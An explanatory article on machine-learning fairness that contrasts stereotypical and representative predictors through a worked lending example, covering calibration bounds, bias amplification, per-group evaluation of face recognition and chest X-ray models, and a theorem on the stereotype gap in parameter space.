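# Stereotypical and representative predictors: how a model can be accurate overall and wrong about a minority group

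## What separates a stereotypical predictor from a representative one

Training data rarely contains equal numbers of examples from every group. A stereotypical predictor learns the pattern of the largest group and applies it to everyone, including a smaller group that follows a different pattern. The model is wrong about the smaller group, but its overall score hardly drops because few of the scored cases come from that group. A representative predictor matches the pattern of every group, however small.

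### The parts of a prediction problem

A predictor is a rule that takes known facts about a person or thing (the features) and guesses an unknown fact (the outcome). *Classification*, a chapter of Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan's textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, gives the example of a lender who uses an applicant's credit history and income to estimate the chance that the applicant will repay a loan. The lender can turn this estimate into a decision by setting a threshold, such as lending to everyone above 50%.

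Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to make the average loss over all past applicants as small as possible. The loss measures how far a prediction is from what happened. Suppose a repaid loan counts as 1 and a default as 0. With squared loss, a common choice, a prediction of 0.7 has a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the applicant repays and 0.7² = 0.49 if the applicant defaults.

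Suppose 100 applicants have identical features and 40 of them repay. The single prediction with the lowest average squared loss for them is 0.4, the share who repaid. *Classification* describes the ideal predictor as a "statistical lookup table" with one such share for every setting of the features. These shares are the conditional distribution of the outcome given the features, which is how likely each outcome is among people with the same features. A finer table would have separate entries for each group, and it would differ from the first wherever people with the same features have different outcome rates in different groups.

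A group is any part of the data that someone can define. "Majority" and "minority" refer only to the number of examples in each group, not to social standing.

### A lender with a thousand applicants

Suppose a lender has records of 970 majority applicants and 30 minority applicants. Half of each group has a gap in its employment record. Among applicants without a gap, 90% repay in both groups. Among those with a gap, 40% of majority applicants and 80% of minority applicants repay. This difference might arise because gaps mostly follow a dismissal in the majority and a move from abroad in the minority, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the reason.

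The lender gets the stereotypical predictor by fitting a model to the 970 majority applicants alone and applying it to all 1,000. The representative predictor gives each combination of group and work history its own true rate.

| Applicants | True share who repay | Stereotypical predictor | Representative predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no gap (485) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Majority, gap (485) | 40% | 40% | 40% |
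| Minority, no gap (15) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Minority, gap (15) | 80% | 40% | 80% |

The two predictors agree on 985 of the 1,000 applicants and differ only on the 15 minority applicants with a gap. A lender who used the stereotypical predictor with a 50% threshold would refuse all 15, though 12 of them would have repaid. This mistake lowers overall accuracy by less than one percentage point.

The representative predictor still makes many errors. It leads the same lender to turn away all 485 majority applicants with a gap, including 194 who would have repaid, because the lender can't distinguish those 194 from the rest using the records. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, define the same predictor as E[Y | X = x, A = a], the expected outcome Y for someone with features x in group a, and call it the calibrated Bayes score. They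 note that it predicts perfectly only when features and group together determine the outcome.

A representative predictor matches the outcomes recorded in the data for every group, but those records can themselves be unjust. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, describe a hypothetical hiring model built from human ratings of past candidates. The model rarely marks women as suitable, and collecting more data on women does not fix this, because the ratings are a poor measure of actual qualification. A predictor that was representative of those ratings for both men and women would reproduce the raters' prejudice.

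### Why there are three predictors

Few lenders would discard the minority's records before training. Ordinary training uses all 1,000 records and is meant to find a third predictor, the full-data predictor, which has the lowest average loss over all the data among the predictors that the chosen type of model can express.

Suppose the lender's model is group-blind, meaning that group membership is not an input, and its only input is whether an applicant has a gap. Of the 500 applicants with a gap, 206 repay (194 in the majority and 12 in the minority), so the full-data predictor gives each of them a 41.2% chance of repaying. The minority's records raise the prediction by 1.2 percentage points, but it is still 38.8 points below the true rate for the 15 minority applicants with a gap, even though training included them and worked as intended.

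Using all the data therefore does not guarantee a representative predictor. Liu and colleagues identify three obstacles, and the lender faces a version of each.

The model has to be able to tell the groups apart, but this does not strictly require a column marked "group". *Classification* explains that many features, each only weakly related to group membership, can together predict it quite reliably. For example, a whole browsing history can be a good predictor of a person's gender even though a visit to one website is a weak one. In the lender's example, the only feature is the employment gap, which is equally common in both groups, so the model cannot use it to tell them apart.

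The model also has to be flexible enough to represent both patterns. A gap lowers the chance of repayment by 50 percentage points in the majority and by 10 in the minority. A scoring sheet that subtracts one fixed amount for a gap and adds another for minority membership cannot represent this difference, even though it takes group membership into account.

The model also needs enough data. If the true repayment rate is 80%, an average of 12 out of 15 applicants will repay, but 10 or 14 would not be unusual. A model that estimated the rate directly from those counts would get 67% or 93%.

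If the lender overcomes all three obstacles, the full-data predictor and the representative predictor are the same. Otherwise they differ, and using one name for both would hide the full-data predictor's failure to be representative.

The point needs some care because the work that named the distinction does use a single name. Bachoc, Bolte and colleagues (2025), in *When majority rules, minority loses*, a paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, study how training on imbalanced data produces what they call stereotypical predictors. They split the loss into two parts,

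L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, L₁ adds up the losses on majority examples and L₀ those on minority examples. Both sums are divided by the total number of examples, so a group with 3% of the examples has 3% of the weight. The groups need not be people: in one of their experiments the minority consists of the roughly 3% of satellite images that look bluish.

Bachoc and colleagues define a stereotypical prediction as a critical point of the majority's loss L₁, a setting of the parameters where the slope of that loss is zero, so training on the majority alone would not change them further. They call a critical point of the total loss L a representative prediction because L takes all the available data into account. This full-data predictor need not be right about every group. The lender's group-blind model, with its 41.2%, would count as representative in their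 sense. The stereotype gap is the distance in parameters between a stereotypical predictor and its full-data partner, and they prove that it is small under severe imbalance. The three obstacles must be absent for this result to extend to a predictor that is right about the minority.

### Two senses of "stereotype"

A stereotypical predictor, in the sense of Bachoc and colleagues, applies the majority's pattern to minority members who played no part in forming it. It contains no belief about the minority, unlike an everyday stereotype, which is a belief about the members of some group, such as that people in Florida are old.

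Research on everyday stereotypes uses the words "stereotypical" and "representative" with meanings nearly opposite to the ones here. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues, 2016) starts from the representativeness heuristic, a mental shortcut that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described. On this account, a trait t is representative of a group G if it is much more common in G than in a comparison group −G, so that the ratio Pr(t | G) / Pr(t | −G) is high. Being over 65 is representative of Floridians because Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in that age bracket, though only about 17% of Floridians are in it. Representative traits come to mind first and so receive too much weight. Red hair is the stereotype of the Irish for the same reason, though only about 10% of them have it.

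One version of the model by Bordalo and colleagues takes the ratio of a trait's probability in a group to its probability in a comparison group, and raises it to a power that sets the strength of the distortion. It multiplies the trait's true probability by the result, then rescales so that the probabilities of all the traits sum to one. In the lender example, the group is minority applicants with a gap, the comparison group is majority applicants with a gap, and the power is set to 1. Repaying has a true probability of 0.8 and a ratio of 0.8/0.4 = 2, which gives 1.6. Defaulting has a true probability of 0.2 and a ratio of 0.2/0.6 = 1/3, which gives about 0.07. After rescaling, the believed chance of repayment is 96%.

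The true figure is 80%. A person who exaggerates the real difference between the groups would believe it is 96%, while the stereotypical predictor erases that difference and gives 40%. Bordalo and colleagues also use "representative" in a different sense. For them, representative traits cause the distortion, whereas a representative predictor is one without distortion.

*Fairness in representation* (Abbasi, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) also uses the psychological sense of stereotyping, treating it as damage to the data before machine learning training starts. In the paper's simplest model, every member of the minority is recorded as closer to one typical member, the exemplar, than they really are. The recorded point is (1 − α)p + αc, where p is the person's true position, c is the exemplar and α is the strength of the stereotype. At α = 1, everyone in the group looks the same.

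To correct the distortion, Abbasi and colleagues assume that the two groups would look alike in undistorted data, and they use the majority's data to reconstruct the minority's. They acknowledge that this assumption can fail, for instance with the heights of men and women. It would fail badly if the lender applied it to repayment. The lender would take the majority's 40% as the minority's true rate, so a method meant to correct stereotypes in the psychological sense would produce a stereotypical predictor.

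### Where the distinction comes from

The underlying worry predates machine learning. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace it to the years after the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, when researchers began to ask whether educational tests discriminated. T. Anne Cleary proposed that a test is biased for a subgroup if a common regression line, the straight line that turns test scores into predicted results, predicts results that are consistently too high or too low for its members. One way to fail Cleary's criterion is to use a line that fits one group to predict the results of another, which is essentially what a stereotypical predictor does.

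Cleary tested the criterion at three state-supported colleges by comparing students' scores on the SAT, an admissions test, with their later grades, and found little evidence of bias. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that larger studies afterwards found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black students than they got, so the errors of a shared rule can evidently favour a group as well as harm it.

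Moritz Hardt's essay *How big data is unfair* (2014) brought the concern to a general audience. One of its examples is a social network that tries to detect fake user names. Among white Americans, a name that nobody else has is a sign of a fake account, but real names are far more varied in some ethnic groups, so the same sign is misleading there. Hardt argued that a standard linear method, trained on the whole population, would essentially recover the solution for the majority. Suresh and Guttag later gave the name "aggregation bias" to the harm that arises when one model serves populations with different conditional distributions. They distinguished it from representation bias, where the data contain too few examples of some group, though the lender has both problems.

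In 1993, Rangachari Anand and colleagues identified an early phase of training in which a neural network favours the majority. Theirs is the earliest study that Bachoc and colleagues know of on how the problem develops during training. The 2025 paper by Bachoc and colleagues introduced the terms "stereotypical predictor" and "representative predictor" and described the geometry.

Its subtitle also mentions "bias amplification", which researchers have studied since at least 2017. That year, in *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues trained a model on photographs in which men made up 33% of the people cooking. In the model's predictions, men made up 16%. Angelina Wang and Olga Russakovsky refined the measure of amplification in *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021), separating errors that infer the activity from the person's gender from errors that infer the gender from the activity.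 Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues used that measure in controlled experiments on images in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), and found amplification mainly where a model can recognise the group more easily than the outcome. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English language learners, defines bias amplification as a disparity between groups that is larger in the predictions than in the training data.

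*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) defines bias amplification differently. Under its definition, a shared model amplifies bias when the difference in error between two groups is larger than it would be if each group had its own model.

The two definitions of amplification lead to opposite conclusions about the lender. In the records, 65% of the majority and 85% of the minority repay, a difference of 20 points. With a 50% threshold, the stereotypical predictor marks half of each group as likely to repay, which removes the difference. The representative predictor marks half of the majority and all of the minority, which widens the difference to 50 points. By the measure that Hall and colleagues use, the representative predictor therefore amplifies and the stereotypical predictor does the reverse. By the definition of Subramonian and colleagues,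 the group-blind model amplifies instead, because separate models would be right about both groups with enough data, while the shared model is almost exact for the majority and 38.8 points off for minority applicants with a gap.

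## Why overall accuracy hides the difference, and which measurements show it

Overall accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct, so each group counts in proportion to its size. With a 50% lending threshold, the lender's stereotypical predictor is 74.4% accurate and the representative predictor is 75.3% accurate.

### The arithmetic of an average

Let p be the minority's share of the cases. Then

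overall accuracy = (1 − p) × majority accuracy + p × minority accuracy.

If two predictors treat the majority identically, the first term is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction:

difference in overall accuracy = p × difference in minority accuracy.

Both of the lender's predictors are right about 75% of majority applicants. Of the 30 minority applicants, the stereotypical predictor is right about 16.5 on average, or 55%. These are the 13.5 without a gap who repay and the 3 with a gap who default. The representative predictor is right about 25.5, or 85%. Because minority applicants are only 3% of the total, this 30-point difference changes overall accuracy by just 0.9 points. Even getting every minority applicant wrong instead of right would lower overall accuracy by only 3 points.

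This weighting matters when a developer chooses between models. Suppose a new model raises minority accuracy from 55% to 85% but lowers majority accuracy by one point. The minority's gain adds 0.9 points to overall accuracy and the majority's loss subtracts 0.97, so a developer who chooses by overall accuracy will keep the old model. A developer who stops training once overall accuracy levels off also gets little warning that the model hasn't yet learned the minority's pattern.

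Chance variation makes the difference even harder to see. On 1,000 test cases, an accuracy near 75% has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 1,000), or about 1.4 points, which is larger than the 0.9-point difference the lender is looking for. If the lender tested each predictor on its own fresh sample, each sample would need nearly 19,000 cases for that difference to equal two of its standard errors.

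Scoring both predictors on the same 1,000 applicants works much better, because the 985 on whom they agree can be ignored. Of the other 15, the representative predictor is right about 12 and the stereotypical predictor about 3. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time. However, this comparison requires a representative predictor, and a lender who had one would already be using it.

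### What a low loss guarantees for a small group

A more hopeful argument is that a model whose loss is close enough to the best possible must be roughly right about every group. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this, and their theorem shows how quickly the guarantee weakens as a group gets smaller.

The theorem relates a predictor's excess risk to a group's calibration error. Excess risk is the predictor's expected loss minus that of the best predictor that knows both the features and the group. A group's calibration error is the average distance between members' scores and the actual outcome rate among members with the same score. In the lender's minority, the stereotypical predictor's scores are exact for the half without a gap and 40 percentage points too low for the half with one, so the calibration error is 0.2.

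Under squared loss, the theorem states that

calibration error in a group ≤ 2 × √(excess risk / the group's share).

Under squared loss, excess risk equals the average squared distance between a predictor's scores and the true rates. Each group contributes its share of the population times its own average squared distance. No contribution can be negative, so the minority's can't exceed the total, and its average squared distance is at most the excess risk divided by its share. The minority's average distance is at most the square root of that bound, because an average of distances never exceeds the square root of the average of their squares. Its calibration error is no larger than its average distance, since errors in opposite directions can cancel among people with the same score.

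The stereotypical predictor is off by 0.4 for 1.5% of applicants, so its excess risk is 0.015 × 0.4² = 0.0024. The minority makes up 3% of applicants, so the bound is 2 × √(0.0024 / 0.03), or 0.57, while the true calibration error is 0.2. If the excess risk were the same but the minority made up 0.5% of applicants, the bound would be 1.39, which is uninformative because calibration error can never exceed 1.

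The factor of 2 is unnecessary for calibration error. The proof in the appendix of Liu and colleagues works without it, which lowers the two bounds to 0.28 and 0.69. The second bound is now a real guarantee, but a very weak one, because the scores could still be wrong by 69 percentage points on average.

The stereotypical predictor does not get worse for each minority applicant as the minority shrinks. With a share of 0.5%, its excess risk would fall to 0.0004 and the bound would stay at 0.57. But the overall loss becomes weaker evidence about errors in the minority group. If a model is within 0.0024 of the best possible loss, it cannot have large errors in a group with half of the cases, but it could in a group with 0.5% of them.

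Liu and colleagues point out that experiments generally can't determine excess risk, because nobody knows the loss of the best predictor. The lender would observe an average squared loss of about 0.166 but couldn't tell whether the best achievable loss was 0.166 or, as it is here, 0.164.

A better proof could not remove the bound's dependence on group size. For any share p below one quarter, Liu and colleagues construct prediction problems in which the smallest group has that share. With n training examples, the calibration error in these problems is at least of order 1/√(pn) with constant probability, while the excess risk of ordinary training falls as fast as 1/n. The calibration error is then of the same order as √(excess risk / p), as in the bound.

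Their experiments gave better results than this worst case. They trained a logistic regression on the Adult dataset, which describes 48,842 people, to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Removing the group attribute from the inputs made the scores only slightly less calibrated, and the 95% intervals for the two groups still overlapped in every tenth of the score range. Intervals can also overlap because there are few cases, so this is weaker evidence for small groups than for large ones. Still, it suggests that ordinary training often produces scores that are roughly calibrated within groups, at least where the other features are informative enough about group membership.

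### Why calibration is not enough either

A predictor can easily be calibrated over the whole population and still be wrong about a minority group. The lender's group-blind full-data predictor is calibrated overall because the 41.2% it predicts for applicants with a gap is the true repayment rate among all such applicants. The error appears only when the lender checks the minority separately.

Checking each group separately is also not enough. Liu and colleagues give the counterexample of a predictor that assigns everyone their group's average. The lender would give every majority applicant 65% and every minority applicant 85%. These figures match the group averages, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated within each group, even though it ignores the employment gap.

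| Predictor | Overall accuracy | Minority accuracy | Minority calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 74.4% | 55% | 20 points |
| Full-data, group-blind | 74.4% | 55% | 19.4 points |
| Group average | 65.6% | 85% | 0 |
| Representative | 75.3% | 85% | 0 |

The group-average predictor matches the representative one on both minority measures. Its low overall accuracy distinguishes it, but only because it is also wrong about the majority. A predictor that gave majority applicants their correct 90% and 40%, and every minority applicant 85%, would match the representative predictor in every column. Its predictions would still be 5 points too low for minority applicants without a gap and 5 points too high for those with one.

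Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, closes this loophole by requiring scores to be calibrated in many groups at once. The groups may overlap, and they include every group that a rule of limited complexity can pick out. If the lender's groups include "minority applicants with a gap", the flat 85% fails, because 80% of those applicants repay. If every row of the lender's original table counts as a group, only the true rates pass, so full multicalibration and representativeness coincide.

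The test has two weaknesses. First, it can only check groups defined by recorded information. If the lender never recorded group membership, the only groups available are "gap" and "no gap", and the 41.2% passes. Second, finer groups contain fewer cases. The repayment rate among 15 minority applicants with a gap has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 20 points, far too wide to reveal a 5-point error. Narrowing it to plus or minus 5 points would take about 250 such applicants. Practical versions of multicalibration therefore allow some tolerance and ignore groups below a minimum size, so they protect the smallest minorities least. Multicalibration can also be a remedy, because a model can be trained to satisfy it.

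### High averages in practice

The clearest recent case involves verbs rather than people. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (Zhang, 2026) trained two small language models to form the past tense of Japanese verbs, using a dataset of 3,958 verbs. Over five training runs, the models averaged 97.2% and 97.0% accuracy.

One group of 37 verbs, 0.9% of the data, resembles a larger class of 1,298. Verbs in the larger class take the ending *-ta*, so *taberu* ("to eat") becomes *tabeta*. The 37 need a doubled consonant, so *akirekaeru* becomes *akirekaetta*. These 37 verbs accounted for 16 of one model's 53 errors (30%) and 22 of the other's 51 (43%). The typical mistake was *akirekaeta*, which treats the verb as a member of the larger class. The counts are small, but a group this size would be very unlikely to produce such large shares of the errors by chance. The errors also take the form expected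 of a stereotypical predictor, and such evidence is rarer than a low score in a small group.

A larger example comes from medical imaging, though its explanation is less certain. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 178,684 chest X-rays to recognise an enlarged heart and tested it on 22,281. Overall accuracy was 87%, but sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model finds, was 0.47. When they used an algorithm to sort the test images into 15 groups, sensitivity ranged from 0.10 to 0.98 across the groups.

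The group with a sensitivity of 0.10 consisted disproportionately of men with a high body mass index. The model missed about nine in ten enlarged hearts in this group, yet its accuracy there was 89%, slightly above the overall figure. This was because fewer than one in ten of the group's images showed the condition, and the model classified 95% of the rest correctly. Accuracy within a group can therefore hide failures on patients with the condition when most of the group is healthy, just as overall accuracy can hide failures on a minority group.

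The lowest sensitivity, 0.10, has a margin of plus or minus 0.10 because the group contained few true cases. The highest, 0.98, comes from a group in which the model marked nearly every image as positive, including 98% of those without the condition. The sorting algorithm used the model's predictions, so it could group images the model had marked as positive, which would almost guarantee a high sensitivity. When Bissoto and colleagues instead grouped the images by recorded attributes such as sex, race and camera position, sensitivity ranged only from 0.39 to 0.60. The study is good evidence that averages conceal groups on which a model performs poorly, but not that this model applied a majority's pattern to those groups, because it doesn't establish what causes the differences.

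The problem first became widely known in face recognition. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems for analysing faces. According to Alsayed's summary in *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness* (2026), the systems had significantly higher error rates for darker-skinned people and women than for lighter-skinned men.

*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports a test of the software that UK police use to search the Police National Database for a face. The laboratory reused images of 401 volunteers and searched for them among about 180,000 police custody photographs. When the volunteer's own photograph was in the database, the software was almost perfect, with a correct top match in 3,510 of 3,513 searches.

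The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was a false positive. The results depend on how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. At a similarity threshold of 0.8, searches returned a false positive for 0.04% of White subjects, 4.0% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Among Black subjects, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

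At a threshold of 0.9, the software produced no false positives, but it found the right person in only 91.9% of searches, compared with nearly all searches without a threshold. It found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects. The choice of threshold therefore determines both how many errors occur and which groups they affect. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces had successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, called it disappointing in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had not heard of the bias earlier despite regular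 contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

The laboratory tested the software's output and did not examine its training data, so its results can't show whether too few images of Black women caused the errors. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes false match rates by age, sex and region of birth in *FRTE Demographics*. It lists under-representation in the training images as one possible cause of demographic differences, and also notes that false positives arise mainly because some faces are anatomically similar.

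### Results for each group, with intervals

The most direct way to find such differences is to compute each measure separately for every group, which is called disaggregated evaluation. For face recognition, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 recommends applying one threshold to everyone and then computing each group's false match rate and false non-match rate, as *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) explains. The system makes a false match when it matches pictures of two different people, and a false non-match when it fails to match two pictures of the same person.

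The standard condenses the results with a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. For D groups with error rates r₁ to r_D and an average rate r̄, it is

G = D / (D − 1) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| / (2D² r̄).

A value of 0 means that all the rates are equal, and 1 means that a single group has all the errors. The police software's false positive rates of 0.04%, 4.0% and 5.5% give 0.57. The single number makes systems easy to compare, but it doesn't show which group has the highest error rate or how common the errors are. Dividing all three rates by a thousand would still give 0.57.

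Accuracy figures for small groups need confidence intervals. If the lender's test set contains 30 minority applicants and the stereotypical predictor is right about 55% of them, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 18 points, from 37% to 73%. The majority's figure of 75% lies just outside that range, which is just enough to suggest that something is wrong. An interval of plus or minus 5 points would require about 380 minority applicants, and a random sample would need nearly 12,700 applicants to contain that many. Recruiting extra minority cases for the test set is usually cheaper, with the groups weighted by their true shares when computing the overall figure. The 401 volunteers in the police tests include 111 Black, 98 Asian and 168 White people, a much more even mix than a random sample of the UK population would provide.

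A small test can also make a system look fairer than it is. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) evaluates software that compares faces in live video with a watchlist. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, only three volunteers set off a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. That was too few to show a statistically significant difference between groups, so the software met the laboratory's criteria for equitable performance. At a threshold of 50, the difference was significant, and with a watchlist of 18,000 faces the software failed those criteria.

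Part of the improvement at the higher threshold is real, because fewer people face a false alert. But finding no significant difference is not evidence that the groups are equal. If none of 60 independently tested people triggers an error, the true error rate could still be almost 5%. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office says it has bought a replacement for the police search software, and that the replacement has "no statistically significant" bias. How reassuring that is depends on how many people and errors the test included.

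Testing many groups creates the opposite risk of finding differences that aren't real. With 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if all the groups are equal. Bissoto and colleagues guard against this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. After the correction, 7 of their 15 groups still differed significantly in sensitivity from the remaining images. The National Physical Laboratory did not apply a correction because stricter tests are more likely to miss real differences.

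### Searching for groups that nobody has labelled

Measuring results per group requires records of the groups, which are often missing in medicine. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in which fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% reported results by age. Even good records may omit factors that affect a model's predictions. The chest X-ray dataset has more than 80 annotated factors, but none separated the images as sharply as the algorithm did.

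Their algorithm simplifies an existing method called DOMINO. It uses CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on pictures and captions, to turn each image into a list of numbers describing its content. It then clusters images that have similar numbers and similar predictions from the model under test. Bissoto and colleagues fitted the clusters on one set of images and measured performance on another, so the clustering could not simply group chance errors in the test set. They then compared each cluster with the recorded attributes to find what its members had in common.

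The method was tested on X-rays altered to create known groups. A bright vertical line was added to some images and a hospital tag to some, with or without the line. Each mark was added more often when the patient had the disease, so that a model would learn to rely on it. The algorithm recovered all four combinations of line and tag without being told about either mark. An analyst who knew about only one mark would have missed much of the difference in performance between the groups.

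Real groups are harder to interpret. Two of the 15 clusters had similar profiles in the recorded attributes but differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and in several clusters the members had no obvious feature in common. The clusters also depend on the model used to describe the images. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical data, the differences in performance were about as large, but the groups changed, and four of them were now associated with lung diseases, whereas none had been before. The algorithm therefore produces one of many possible divisions of the data. The smallest cluster in the main experiment held 223 images, 1% of the test set, so a rarer minority could remain hidden inside a larger cluster.

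Auditors concerned with stereotypes in the everyday sense can take another approach. Navon, Reingold and Shen (2025), in *Fairness with Respect to Stereotype Predictors*, observe that researchers measure stereotypes by many criteria, which can conflict. Two auditors who use different criteria can therefore reach different verdicts on the same model. The paper brings a broad class of auditing methods into one framework based on stereotype predictors. These are tools for auditing a model, unlike the similarly named stereotypical predictors, which are models an auditor might want to detect. The paper also relates fairness with respect to stereotype predictors to existing definitions of fairness between groups, and gives guidance on choosing one predictor or a set.

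### When differences between groups mislead

A difference in performance between groups is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that a model has failed the group with worse results. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible predictor for every group will usually perform better for some groups than others.

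The lender's representative predictor is correct for 75% of the majority and 85% of the minority, although it gives everyone the true rate. Its error rates differ even more. Using it, the lender refuses 31% of the majority applicants who would have repaid and none of the minority applicants who would have. An auditor who demanded equal accuracy or equal error rates would reject this predictor.

Accuracy can also differ between groups when there is only one pattern to learn. Suppose a gap meant the same in both groups, so that 90% of applicants without one and 40% of those with one repaid, but 80% of the minority had a gap, compared with half of the majority. A predictor that gave probabilities of 90% and 40% would be exactly right about both groups. Its accuracy would still be 75% in the majority and 66% in the minority, because the outcome is harder to predict for people with a gap and they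 make up a larger share of the minority.

Pfohl and colleagues propose controlled evaluation to separate such cases. The analyst chooses a control variable, such as the features, and reweights the whole population until that variable is distributed as it is in the group of interest. The test statistic is

T = performance in the group − performance in the reweighted population.

In the example with one pattern, reweighting the population so that 80% have a gap lowers accuracy to 66%. T is then zero, so the mix of features explains the whole difference.

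The choice of control variable determines what the test can detect. In the original lender example, gaps are equally common in both groups, so controlling for them changes nothing. T is −19.4 points for the stereotypical predictor and +9.7 for the representative one. Both values differ from zero because the groups repay at different rates given the same features, so this control can't distinguish a good predictor from a bad one. Controlling for the score does distinguish them. T is still −19.4 for the stereotypical predictor, because a score of 40% corresponds to a different repayment rate in each group, but it is zero for the representative predictor.

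These controls work best on models that already fit the data well. In the example with one pattern, a group-blind predictor that gave everyone with a gap a 95% chance of repaying would be badly wrong, but equally so in both groups, so controlling for features would again show zero difference between them. Controlling for the score has the same weakness as any calibration test, so the group-average predictor passes it. Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend using controlled evaluation alongside ordinary per-group results, and choosing the control variables from knowledge of how the data arose.

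Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census survey data, with groups defined by race and ethnicity. When the task was to predict who had public health insurance, adding group membership to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the features generally did not explain the differences in performance. When the task was to predict income, group membership helped less and differences in the features explained more. In an income result close to the lender's problem, a given score did not mean the same thing for the small group recorded as "Other" as it did for the rest of the population. Adding group membership to the inputs did not fix this, but fitting a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the data contained relatively few of its members.

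All of these measurements depend on the test data resembling the population the model will be used on. If a lender had lost more defaulters' files from one group than from the other, a model could be accurate for both groups in the surviving files but wrong about one of them among new applicants. Pfohl and colleagues show that neither per-group results nor their own controls are reliable in such cases unless the analyst makes explicit assumptions about how the records went missing.

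## How close the two predictors lie in a model's parameters

Another way to compare two models is by their parameters. A trained model with d parameters is a point in d-dimensional space, and the distance between two models is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their parameters. Bachoc and colleagues prove that the stereotypical predictor and the full-data predictor are close together when the minority is small enough and the loss has a suitable shape. In linear regression, this usually means that adding the minority's data barely helps the minority, but in a neural network, closeness in parameters can tell us much less about how much that data helps.

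### What the theorem assumes

The theorem splits the loss into L(θ) = L₁(θ) + L₀(θ), where L₀, the minority's part, shrinks with the minority's share of the data. The gradient, ∇L, lists the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter and is zero at a critical point. The Hessian, ∇²L, is the matrix of second derivatives, which gives the curvature in every direction. Near a minimum, the loss rises steeply in directions of high curvature and stays almost flat in directions of zero curvature.

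In the version that Bachoc and colleagues presented at NeurIPS, the assumptions apply within some region K of the parameter space and use four constants, δ, c, M and τ:

- Wherever the majority's slope is small, ‖∇L₁(θ)‖ ≤ c, the majority's loss curves up or down by at least δ in every direction. This is a strong form of the Morse property, which requires that no critical point have a direction of zero curvature.
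- The curvature of L₁ and the curvature of L₀ each change by at most M per unit of distance.
- The minority's slope and curvature never exceed τ.
- The minority's influence is small relative to the other constants: τ < min(c/2, δ/8, δ²/32M).

Under these assumptions, every critical point θ̂₁ of the majority's loss in K has exactly one partner θ̂ among the critical points of the total loss in K, and the reverse also holds. The distance between partners, which is the stereotype gap, satisfies

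‖θ̂₁ − θ̂‖ ≤ 4τ/δ.

The ratio τ/δ is like the force on a spring divided by its stiffness. The minority's examples pull the parameters away from the majority's optimum with a force of at most τ, and the majority's curvature δ limits how far the parameters move. Halving the number of minority examples, with everything else about the two groups unchanged, roughly halves τ and therefore the bound.

### Why the critical points come in pairs

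The proof uses Newton's method, a procedure for finding a point where the slope is zero. In one dimension, the method divides the current slope by the current curvature and moves that far, downhill or uphill, towards such a point. With many parameters, it does the same with the whole Hessian in place of the curvature.

Suppose Newton's method starts at θ̂₁ and looks for a critical point of the total loss. The slope of the majority's loss is zero at θ̂₁, so the total slope equals the minority's, which is at most τ. The total curvature is at least δ − τ, which is more than 7δ/8 because τ is below δ/8. The first step is therefore at most τ/(7δ/8) = 8τ/(7δ) long.

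If the curvature were the same everywhere, this step would land exactly on a critical point. Otherwise the method has to correct itself with further steps, and they might not settle anywhere. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem guarantees that they do if

(length of first step) × (rate at which curvature changes) / (curvature at the start) ≤ 1/2.

L is the sum of two functions whose curvatures each change at a rate of at most M, so the curvature of L changes at a rate of at most 2M. The condition τ < δ²/32M then keeps the left-hand side below about 0.08, so the steps converge. They also stay within twice the length of the first step, so L has a critical point within about 2.3τ/δ of θ̂₁, which is inside the bound of 4τ/δ.

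The argument also works in reverse. At a critical point of the total loss, the two groups' slopes cancel, so the majority's slope is at most τ, which is less than c. The first assumption therefore applies, and the majority's loss has curvature at least δ. Newton's method applied to L₁ then leads to a critical point of the majority's loss. The Newton–Kantorovich theorem also rules out a second critical point nearby, so no two critical points share a partner.

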